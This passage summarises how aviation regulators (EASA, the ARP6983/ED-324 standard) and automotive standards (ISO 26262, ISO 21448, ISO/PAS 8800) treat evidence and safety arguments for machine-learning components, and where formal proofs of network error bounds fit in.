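EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. It applies the same principle to AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need its own approval if someone independently verifies all its output. Network verifiers are not AI-based tools, but the same reasoning would apply to them if a separate program checked their proofs.

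The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also worked on a joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It covers the process of specifying, training and verifying machine learning for aircraft, so it doesn't set a permitted error for any particular network.

### Guidance for road vehicles

Burgio and colleagues call compliance with standards such as ISO 26262 essential for automotive software. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network that misjudges a distance in fog may have no fault in this sense.

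ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. Developers have to identify conditions that can trigger these hazards, such as a low sun, and test the vehicle in known dangerous scenarios. They also need evidence that unknown dangerous scenarios are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including the choice of training data, and calls for a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

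Neither document requires formal proof. A proved error bound could support the safety argument within its operating domain, but developers would still need driving data to show how often cars leave that domain and whether they detect this in time.
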